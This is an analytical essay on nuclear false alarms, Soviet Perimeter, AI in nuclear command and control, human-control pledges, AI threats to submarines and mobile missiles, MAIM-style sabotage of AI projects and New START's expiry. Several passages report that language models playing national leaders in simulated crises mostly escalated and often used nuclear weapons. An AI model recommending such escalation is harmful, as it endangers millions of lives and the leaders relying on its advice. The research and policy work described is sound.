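In 1945 Japanese propagandists called on the whole nation to die fighting, and the army was training civilians to resist an invasion with bamboo spears. Japan surrendered that year after losing about 3 million of its more than 70 million people, or roughly 4 per cent, a far smaller share than Paraguay had lost.

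Within four days in August 1945, the United States dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union declared war, which ended Japan's hope that Moscow would help negotiate a peace. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration mattered more. The six men directing the war were evenly split over what terms to accept, and Emperor Hirohito chose surrender. Some officers seized the palace grounds to stop him from broadcasting his decision, but senior commanders refused to join them. Millions of soldiers overseas, trained never to surrender, then laid down their weapons. The Allies let the emperor keep his throne.

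Popular revolt ended neither war. López fought until he had almost no army left, while Hirohito chose to stop and his forces obeyed. Machines might obey an order to surrender more reliably than Japan's officers did, if the order could reach them. But López's war ended with his death because nobody was willing or able to continue it, whereas machines that already had their orders might keep fighting after their leader died.

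### When soldiers refused to fight

Ordinary people have sometimes helped to stop a war. In early 1917 soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds they had been ordered to suppress. The tsar abdicated within days, and Russia left the First World War the following year. French soldiers also mutinied that spring, but most refused only to attack and kept defending their trenches.

Germany is the clearest case. In October 1918 its admirals planned a last battle against the British fleet while their government was seeking an armistice. Many sailors refused to go, which stopped an operation that an uncrewed fleet would have carried out. Their mutiny grew into a revolution that brought down the Kaiser.

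Leaders who want to continue a hopeless war have had to worry about refusals of this kind. An automated army would remove that worry, but not the material limits on war. Japan made peace with Russia in 1905 partly because it was running out of money, and by the summer of 1945 its navy had almost no fuel. Paraguay fought until it had hardly any men left. An automated army would have to stop when it ran out of machines or power, possibly while most of the population was still alive.

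## False alarms and nuclear command: what the records and present rules show

A government could start a nuclear war if it wrongly believed that enemy missiles were on their way. Early-warning systems have produced many false alarms since 1960, and in every known case people realised the mistake before anyone launched a missile. Writers who want humans to keep control of nuclear weapons often cite these cases. The records support their argument, but less clearly than popular accounts suggest, because people helped to cause some of the alarms and other machines helped to expose them.

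### The rising moon, 1960

The United States built its first big radar for detecting long-range missiles at Thule in Greenland. It swept the sky with two fans of radio pulses, one above the other. A missile climbing from the Soviet Union would cross them, and computers would estimate its path and where it would land.

On 5 October 1960, days after the radar came into use, the moon rose through its lower fan-shaped beam and, 20 minutes later, its upper one. The echoes set off the highest alarm level at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Ray explains in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study, that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because it was not followed by predictions of where missiles would land.

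*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives a more frightening version in which the radar signalled a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Other retellings add that officers were reassured because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York. Ray's account includes neither detail.

Planners had wanted Thule to have tracking radars, which would have helped filter out false alarms, but a tight budget left the site without one until 1961. Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Vehicles near the radar, electronic test equipment and orbiting satellites then caused more false alarms, and each needed its own correction.

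### Test data on the live system, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives the number of missiles displayed as 1,400.

According to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), officers noticed within a minute signs that did not fit a real attack. The warning satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have picked them up showed none. An emergency conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real.

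The officers could check the screen against sensors whose data reached them by a separate route, so they did not need unusual intuition to recognize that the alarm was false.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) says that software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent a simulated attack to the live display. It calls the newspapers' story, that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators had tried for four months to reproduce the fault without success, and that it might have come from a person, a computer or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused the money.

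Ten fighter aircraft took off during the alarm. The plane from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without him on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still complained that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might see American precautions, take their own and start a chain reaction. A US defence official would not rule it out, and said he hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

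The best-known part of the story comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, a former White House official, who was repeating what Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had told him. In this account, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

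Brzezinski may have been remembering a different alarm. On 3 June 1980, false warnings appeared at 2:26 a.m. because a faulty chip replaced some zeros in NORAD's messages with 2s. That would fit the hour and the figure of 2,200 missiles in Gates's story, and Odom listened to that night's emergency call too. This is only an inference, but it is a reason not to rely on the story for how close Carter came to having to decide in November 1979.

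### Petrov's decision, 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile and then several more, five in total by most accounts. Relations were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew the system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time improving Oko's programs, and says the system had entered service before it was fully ready. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from clouds for the false alarm.

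It is doubtful that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles if Petrov had reported an attack, although people often say that he prevented a nuclear war. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarises a 2026 article in which the political scientist Nathan Orlando argues that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch. But the computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it before anyone acted. Soviet plans at the time also appear to have required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before a launch. A mistaken report from Petrov might still have led the leadership to ready its forces, which would have been dangerous in that month.

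Both Petrov and a semi-official Russian history describe the alarm, though the history gives the month as July. But what we know about his thinking comes largely from interviews he gave years later.

### Who made the mistakes, and who caught them

After the alarms of June 1980, two US senators investigated the warning system. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or equipment changes in 18 months, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Officers called a more senior conference only four times:

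- in October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile
- in November 1979, because of the test data
- in March 1980, when one of four missiles in a Soviet training exercise seemed to be on an unusual course
- in June 1980, because of the faulty chip

The system also had a final stage, a conference that would include the president, but nobody had ever called one.

The October alarm was more worrying than the lack of a presidential conference suggests. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom wrote that a radar had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon. He received a call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

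After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that a new rule on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases of test data passing as real, on successive days in March 1980. On the first day a computer treated a simulated target as real, and on the second an operator put a switch in the wrong position. Everyone involved in the second test knew about it in advance, so they recognised the error quickly.

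In June, bomber crews started their engines because Strategic Air Command's rules required the duty officer to alert them at any sign of an attack. Three days later, NORAD recreated the fault's conditions to find its cause, and the crews had to start their engines again. Afterwards, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's messages with direct data from the sensors before acting.

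Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

Both could be right, since a check that works well in peacetime might fail in a great-power war. In 1979, officers were reassured when satellites and radars detected no missiles, because they knew the sensors were working normally. If an enemy had already jammed or destroyed some of those sensors, the lack of a detection would be much weaker evidence that no missiles had been launched.

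### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. The National Security Archive's summary, which relies on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes Perimeter as less automatic than people often suggest when they call it a doomsday machine that could start a nuclear war by itself.

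In that account, Perimeter would respond to a combination of signs, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the political and military leadership. A few fairly junior officers in a deep bunker could then decide to retaliate without fresh permission from Moscow. They would do this by launching special rockets that would transmit launch orders to nuclear missiles in their silos.

Perimeter therefore does include a human step, but nobody outside Russia can say how much of a safeguard it is. The crew might be free to refuse, or might have strict instructions to launch once the conditions were met. Public evidence doesn't establish how the system measures those conditions or what it would do if its sensors failed. Russian officers have said that Perimeter is still in service, but they haven't shown how the present version works, and there is no good public evidence that it uses modern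 AI.

Perimeter could reduce the danger of a false alarm. Leaders who trusted it could wait for proof of an attack, because their country would still retaliate if they were killed. But a mistake in the system could be catastrophic, particularly if an accidental explosion or a limited nuclear attack happened while communications were down. A government could also use automation to back up an aggressive threat. Schwartz and Horowitz explored this in experiments about a hypothetical invasion of Estonia.

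### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Before launching nuclear weapons, people in the command system have to detect an attack, judge what the enemy is doing, prepare options, advise the leader and send orders. AI could help or do harm at each stage.

| Stage | How AI could help | How AI could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Separate missiles from other objects and spot faulty sensors | Misread something absent from its training data |
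| Intelligence | Find a pattern in more data than analysts can read | Present a guess about enemy intentions as a fact |
| Planning | Prepare more options, including limited ones | Produce plans faster than people can test their assumptions |
| Advice | Point out evidence or choices that tired officials have missed | Push a leader towards escalation |
| Communications | Detect hackers and reroute messages around damage | Block a real order or pass on a false one |
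| Launch | Ensure retaliation after the leaders are dead | Turn an error into an attack with no chance to reconsider |

The case for using AI in warning is strong. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. AI might also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect that a sensor is giving strange readings. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, says he thinks AI has to be used in every part of nuclear command except the decision to fire.

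The old false alarms suggest where such tools would help most. A program that checked NORAD's outgoing messages against its sensor data would have caught the chip fault in 1980, and NORAD added a simple check of this kind without any AI. Better software might also have recognised the sunlight that triggered Oko's false alarm. The moon would have been harder for a system trained on missile flights, because its training data would not have included a moonrise. In 1979 the false data came from a simulation designed to look like an attack, so an AI system that received only the data on NORAD's screen might well have classified it as a real one.

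Combining all the sensor data in one AI system could create a new weakness. Officers exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 by comparing information that had reached them by separate routes. If one program merged all that information, a fault in the program could affect all the evidence a commander saw, so the commander would still need a way to look at the original readings.

More accurate warning systems would also make false alarms more convincing. The table below uses invented figures to show how likely an alarm is to be real if the system never misses an attack.

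| Chance of a real attack each day | False alarm on 1 day in 1,000 | False alarm on 1 day in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm period: 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% |
| Severe crisis: 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |

In a calm period, almost every alarm from even a very accurate system is false, but in a severe crisis the same alarm has an even chance of being real. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises that chance to 91 per cent, so a leader would have more reason to believe each remaining alarm.

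The improvement would probably still make an accidental war less likely. If false alarms became ten times rarer, mistaken launches would become more common only if leaders became more than ten times as likely to launch in response to each one. That could happen if a government that had planned to wait for explosions came to trust its sensors enough to adopt launch on warning.

AI used for intelligence could be dangerous even if warning systems worked perfectly. If it helped one country find another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. Some evidence from simulations also suggests that language models can favour escalation, a reason for caution about using them as advisers.

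For now, military AI seems to be spreading faster outside nuclear command than inside it, but Scharre and Depp said in War on the Rocks that the Pentagon was still working on AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattacks.

### When a human decision becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and overlook evidence that it is wrong. This bias could grow as machines become more reliable. Petrov had reason to doubt his warning system because it was new and he knew its faults. An officer whose AI system had been right a thousand times would find it much harder to reject the next warning.

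Constant false alarms may keep operators sceptical, but they are a poor way to do it because they can also make operators careless. An officer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms could dismiss a real warning. In 1979 Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

Suppose one AI system filters sensor readings, another estimates the enemy's intentions and a third ranks the possible responses. The president then has six minutes to choose from a short list. A human still makes the final decision, but with almost no chance to question the conclusions behind it. Isabelle Williams makes a similar argument in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She doubts that having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must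 approve an action, guarantees meaningful control when people need AI to keep up.

Removing AI would not solve the whole problem, because a president with six minutes to decide already depends on summaries from officers and computers. Well-designed AI could make those summaries more accurate, flag disagreements between sensors or give the president another minute to think. The human decision is more meaningful if the president can see what the system is unsure about and can safely wait.

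### The present rules

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear strategy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments later that year.

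McGuire says that when he first suggested such a promise, in 2021, Pentagon officials found the idea strange. China joined in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior arms control official, calls this a shared statement of intent but does not call it an agreement. The two governments included the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting.

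The Chinese and American statement is narrower than the 2022 American promise. It covers only the decision itself, while the American promise also covers "informing" the decision, which could include warning and advice. Neither text specifies how much a person must know, how much time they must have to think or whether they must be able to check the machine's evidence. A system like Perimeter might satisfy a simple rule requiring human control, because a crew in a bunker would still launch the rockets.

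The US defence authorization act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not undermine the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act does not bar AI from shaping the warning or advice that leads to the decision. American law also does not require a second official to agree with the president, so the human in control could be one badly informed or reckless person.

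Several proposals from late 2026 are meant to make these promises more concrete. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews, regular independent checks for ways that weapons could be used by accident or without permission. She argues that reviewers now need to look for AI throughout the nuclear system, including in intelligence and targeting. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, but neither assumption is safe with AI.

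Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements between states that turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. Such an agreement might require two independent sources of warning, a record of when officers overruled the AI, and a direct view of the sensor data. Each would have caught or helped to explain at least one of the old false alarms.

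In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) asks which nuclear safeguards should apply to AI-controlled armies. He recommends checking that orders are genuine, limiting how much of the force any one part of the system can control, and requiring more than one party to approve a major use of force. He expects leaders to welcome safeguards against hackers and faulty AI, because these protect their power, but to resist a rule that lets someone else block their orders.

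### Can anyone check?

Governments would struggle to verify any of these commitments. Satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot show whether a person or a program has judged a warning. Inspectors would need access to some of a country's most secret software, which might reveal how to attack it. Even if a government let them in, it could install different software after they left. Vaddi points out that countries already keep their military uses of AI secret.

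A government might falsely deny having an automated launch system to avoid criticism, or pretend to have one to frighten an enemy.

The promises could still have some value, because most leaders don't want a computer to start a nuclear war without their permission. That reluctance may hold in peacetime even without inspections. It would be weakest if leaders feared that an enemy could kill them before they could respond, as Soviet leaders did when they built Perimeter.

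## Strategic analysis: could AI put nuclear retaliation in doubt?

A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate has several options, and most of them make nuclear war more likely. It can launch its missiles on warning of an attack. It can move submarines and mobile missiles out of their bases, which protects them but may look like preparation for an attack. It can let junior officers launch without orders from the capital, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. It can also strike first, before it loses its weapons.

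For the weaker side, firing first is usually a bad choice. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and expects only five to survive an enemy attack. It could use all 100 by firing first, but could not destroy the enemy's much larger force, so it would provoke the attack it feared. Its leaders would have reason to fire first only if they were almost certain of an attack anyway, or hoped that one or two explosions would frighten the enemy into stopping. Launch on warning lets them wait until an attack seems to have begun, so they are more likely to choose that policy, even though it makes every false alarm more dangerous.

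*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) gave an early account of how AI might create this fear, based on workshops RAND held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security. Geist and Lohn argued that AI could do harm merely by seeming able to find a country's missiles, and that a system that almost worked might be more dangerous than one that fully worked. They saw signs of this fear in Russia, which had once planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. Worried that the United States might learn to find the mobile missiles, Russia developed a new large missile, the Sarmat, which it would probably have to launch while an American attack was still under way.

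An attacker could try to destroy the enemy's weapons on the ground and at sea, stop launch orders from getting through, or shoot down missiles in flight. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who analysed these approaches in Foreign Affairs, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that all three would probably remain very difficult even with AI. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to disarm a rival by the mid-2030s.

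### Finding submarines

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. But the ocean is noisy and modern submarines are very quiet. Nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals from many sensors. Sonar might pick up a faint sound, a magnetic detector might notice the disturbance from a steel hull, and a radar satellite might see traces of a wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

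But a more sensitive detector produces more false alarms. If software checked 10,000 patches of ocean and wrongly reported a submarine in 1 per cent of them, the attacker would have 100 false targets to investigate. The defender can create more by playing submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers, and can jam or sabotage the sensors.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) argues that missile submarines should remain reliable for at least another 20 years. It expects new sensors to help defenders more than attackers, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near its own coast than in distant waters. China and Russia keep their missile submarines near their own coasts, where mines, aircraft and other ships can protect them. American missile submarines hide in the open ocean and need little protection. American attack submarines are the most serious threat to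 the Russian and Chinese boats, but the United States had only 50 of them in 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, satellites, AI and advanced acoustics, and reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that only AI processing of sonar recordings improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual.

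Pimpale is more optimistic about satellites. He proposes large fleets of them, some using radar to look for wakes and others using lasers that could detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) also warned that submarines might eventually be unable to avoid detection. Sanchez studied satellite sensors and did not find them promising, so Pimpale's case depends on AI producing advances that Sanchez does not foresee. We can't rule out such advances, but the evidence so far suggests that submarines will remain hard to find.

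Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. As Cote (2019) explains, how easily a submarine can hide depends on whose it is, who is looking for it and where. But according to Winter-Levy, even in those decades the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear force at once.

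A more immediate danger is that a navy could threaten an enemy's nuclear forces without meaning to. China's attack submarines and missile submarines can operate in the same waters. In a conventional war, the United States might hunt the attack submarines to protect its ships, and Chinese leaders might think it was trying to disarm them. Better AI sonar would make that fear more reasonable.

### How many submarines have to survive?

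Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a risk of about 40 per cent that at least one survives. To cut that risk to about 5 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.5 per cent chance of destroying each submarine.

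One submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Most carry fewer, but even a few dozen warheads could destroy many of the attacker's largest cities.

The outcomes would probably not be independent, because the attacker would use the same sensors, software and communications against every submarine. A flaw in any of these could save several submarines at once. The table keeps the 95 per cent average but varies how closely the outcomes are linked. In the middle row, the attacker's system has a 90 per cent chance of working. Each submarine has a 1 per cent chance of surviving if the system works and a 41 per cent chance if it fails.

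| How the outcomes are linked | Chance of destroying all ten | Average number of survivors if any survive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 1.2 |
| Partly linked | 81% | 2.7 |
| All survive or none do | 95% | 10 |

Linked outcomes make complete success more likely but also make failure much worse. The attacker could not test its system against every submarine at once, so it would not know which row described its situation.

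If the enemy had 100 mobile missiles as well as submarines, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each missile, independently, the chance of destroying them all would be 37 per cent. The chance of destroying every submarine and every mobile missile would then be only about 22 per cent.

### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath nets. AI is well suited to looking for them. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training software. The US military was already researching the idea in the late 1980s, including a project meant to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles.

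The attacker also has to hit the truck before it drives away. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck could travel almost 7 kilometres during a missile's ten-minute flight. During a half-hour flight it could travel 20 kilometres, and the attacker would have to cover an area nine times as large.

Geist and Lohn report a RAND estimate that an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, from missiles with a ten-minute flight, to be confident of destroying one launcher. With 100-kiloton warheads it would need five. Destroying 100 launchers would take 300 of the larger warheads. If the defender sent out four convincing decoys with each launcher, the attacker would have 500 targets and need 1,500 warheads, most of the 1,770 that the United States had deployed in January 2026. Decoys, nets and faster trucks are much simpler than the AI needed to defeat them. A defender could also destroy some of the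 attacker's satellites, though doing so in a crisis could provoke an attack.

Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads to destroy each launcher, and from very close range even conventional weapons might be enough. A threat to use conventional weapons is easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war, so Geist and Lohn think these weapons could be particularly dangerous in a crisis. A country that saw a rival massing them near its borders might believe it had only minutes to use its missiles or lose them. Rivals could reduce this danger by agreeing to keep such weapons a minimum distance from each other's launchers.

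### Preventing a launch

An attacker that could not find every missile might try to stop the enemy from launching the rest. Hackers could disable warning sensors, block launch orders or corrupt the computers that relay them. Winter-Levy sees cyberattacks as the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess, because governments keep the details of their command networks secret. Even a short delay could give the attacker more time to find submarines and launchers.

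The main obstacle to blocking a retaliation order is that nuclear powers have many ways to send one. The American nuclear command system contains more than 150 separate systems, some of its equipment may not be digital, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Even cutting every connection might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, and the letter may order retaliation. Russia's Perimeter system is also meant to make retaliation possible when leaders cannot send an order.

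Hackers would also have to stay inside the enemy's network, perhaps for years, without knowing whether their software would work when needed. They could practise on a copy of the network, but it would be only as accurate as their knowledge of the original. If the enemy found them, it might conclude that an attack was about to begin, even if they were only gathering information. Pimpale, who is generally more worried than Winter-Levy and Lalwani, also doubts that AI could completely take over a system for launching on warning. But he thinks AI might find software flaws that would let an attacker delay warnings or make officers doubt them.

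### Missile defence

A defence against long-range missiles has less than half an hour to detect them, predict their paths and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. The enemy can fire many missiles at once and release decoys that resemble warheads. AI could help tell warheads from decoys and predict where the warheads are going, but it would need good data on the decoys, and the enemy could deliberately make its missile tests misleading.

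Cost is another obstacle. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Adding decoys is usually much cheaper than adding interceptors. A country could also avoid missile defences, as Russia hopes to do with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean by itself.

Missile defence becomes much more useful after a first strike. If it stopped 90 per cent of warheads, 150 out of 1,500 would still get through. But if a first strike had left the enemy with only 50, about five would. A rival may therefore see missile defence as preparation for a first strike, even if the government building it calls it purely protective.

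Pimpale argues that AI could make this combination affordable by cutting the cost of military hardware to a tenth of what it is now. He proposes putting tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and bases his estimate partly on the financial accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration 21 to 22 per cent, and production 31 to 51 per cent. Even if AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only by half to two-thirds. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by at least two-thirds. Pimpale expects large savings there too, because the price of many parts mainly reflects design and testing. But building factories and launching rockets would still take time, and a rival would see the satellites going up.

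He also thinks AI could weaken the moral barrier to a first strike. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads and little fallout, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. He thinks the victim would then have to surrender, possibly ending the war within hours. That would be terrible, but far from extinction. The much larger danger would come from a failed strike that left the victim able to retaliate.

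### Would a leader trust the AI?

Lalwani asks what a U.S. president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have no way to test the report before risking U.S. cities on it. This gives the defender an advantage, because it only has to leave the attacker in serious doubt, not hide every weapon perfectly.

AI may also help the defender create that doubt. Geist has since argued that AI could improve military deception so much that it would act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. At the earlier RAND workshops, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's missiles well enough to threaten its ability to retaliate. Another group, which included an expert on AI that generates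 realistic fakes, thought a country could fool any such system.

But the uncertainty that deters an attacker can also frighten the defender. A president might consider a 40 per cent chance of failure far too high to risk an attack, but the country under threat might still find a 60 per cent chance of losing all its submarines intolerable. It might then adopt launch on warning even though its rival had no intention of attacking. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) likewise expect states to take dangerous steps to protect their ability to retaliate if advanced AI threatens it.

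The risk may be greatest when a new capability first appears, since neither side has much experience of its faults. People may later trust it too little instead of too much. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls such periods "trust gaps" and argues that beliefs about AI progress, as well as the progress itself, affect which nuclear risks governments accept.

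Almost all the defender's countermeasures take time. Building decoys, quieter submarines or new communications could take months or years, which would be fast enough if AI improved gradually. But Lalwani accepts that very sudden progress could change the conclusion. A country might then have a brief advantage before its rival could respond, and both sides would know it was temporary.

### Attacking a rival's AI projects

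A country that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack the AI project that threatened it, which would be a case of the commitment problem. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of such attacks to prevent a race. If one country seemed close to building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), its rivals would disable the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

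The proposal assumes that rivals would feel threatened by the leading country's AI project whatever happened, because that country could either dominate them with its AI or lose control of it, which might endanger everyone. Rivals would start with secret sabotage or cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Ideally, a country that expected this response would never start such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a unilateral race would be much worse. They expect it would typically lead to extreme escalation, and describe the death of everyone as the worst foreseeable outcome.

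*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it. A government that could not see that work clearly might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late.

Successful sabotage could also make the next attack more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to racing, but warns that countries may learn to protect their AI projects from spies and hackers. If only missile attacks could then stop a project, the situation would become dangerously unstable. Repeated sabotage would also add to the risk, because if each act had a 2 per cent chance of starting a war, twenty would carry a combined risk of about 33 per cent.

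Governments have sabotaged weapons programmes without starting a larger war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea was far weaker than the United States. None of these cases shows how China or the United States would respond if the other bombed its data centres.

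The motive for such an attack depends partly on whether countries can still count on being able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited power over Russia on issues over which Russia would risk nuclear war. Similarly, a country confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack could tolerate a rival's lead in AI. If it believed that lead would soon let the rival disarm it, waiting would look much more dangerous.

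### The end of New START

One scenario at the 2017 RAND workshops involved the collapse of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). It counted each bomber as one warhead, so independent estimates of deployed warheads were somewhat higher.

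Much of the treaty had stopped working before it expired. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), stopped exchanging the required data. Even so, both countries said they were still observing the limits.

President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not accept and said he wanted a new treaty that included China. The two governments agreed in February that they should start talks soon, but in late September the Kremlin was still complaining that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

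Without limits, each country could load more of its stored warheads onto missiles and bombers. The United States has about 1,900 usable warheads in reserve. Deploying more would help a country keep some after an attack, but it would also let that country attack more of its rival's launchers and decoys, so the rival might deploy more too. China could reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would make its retaliation more secure but give American planners another reason to expand.

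The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing those risks. The statement also gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

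China has long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Trump said Chinese officials had asked whether he would give up 2,000 warheads in return for a halt to their build-up, and that he would find this hard. President Xi did not repeat China's usual condition in his published remarks, which may leave some room for talks.

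AI could make a new treaty harder to negotiate. Pimpale suggests limits on missile interceptors, satellite fleets and the computing power used for military research, but he doubts that a country with a clear lead in AI would give up that lead. Its rivals would also have to check that it was complying, and the United States and Russia no longer inspect even each other's missiles.

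## Simulations in which language models run nuclear crises

A staff officer in a crisis could give a language model the latest reports of enemy troop movements and ask it to suggest a response. Researchers have studied what models might recommend by having them play national leaders in invented crises. Most of the models escalated, and in the best-known experiment they often used nuclear weapons. How well these results predict what models would do in a real war depends heavily on how each game's rules shaped their choices.

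### The first experiments

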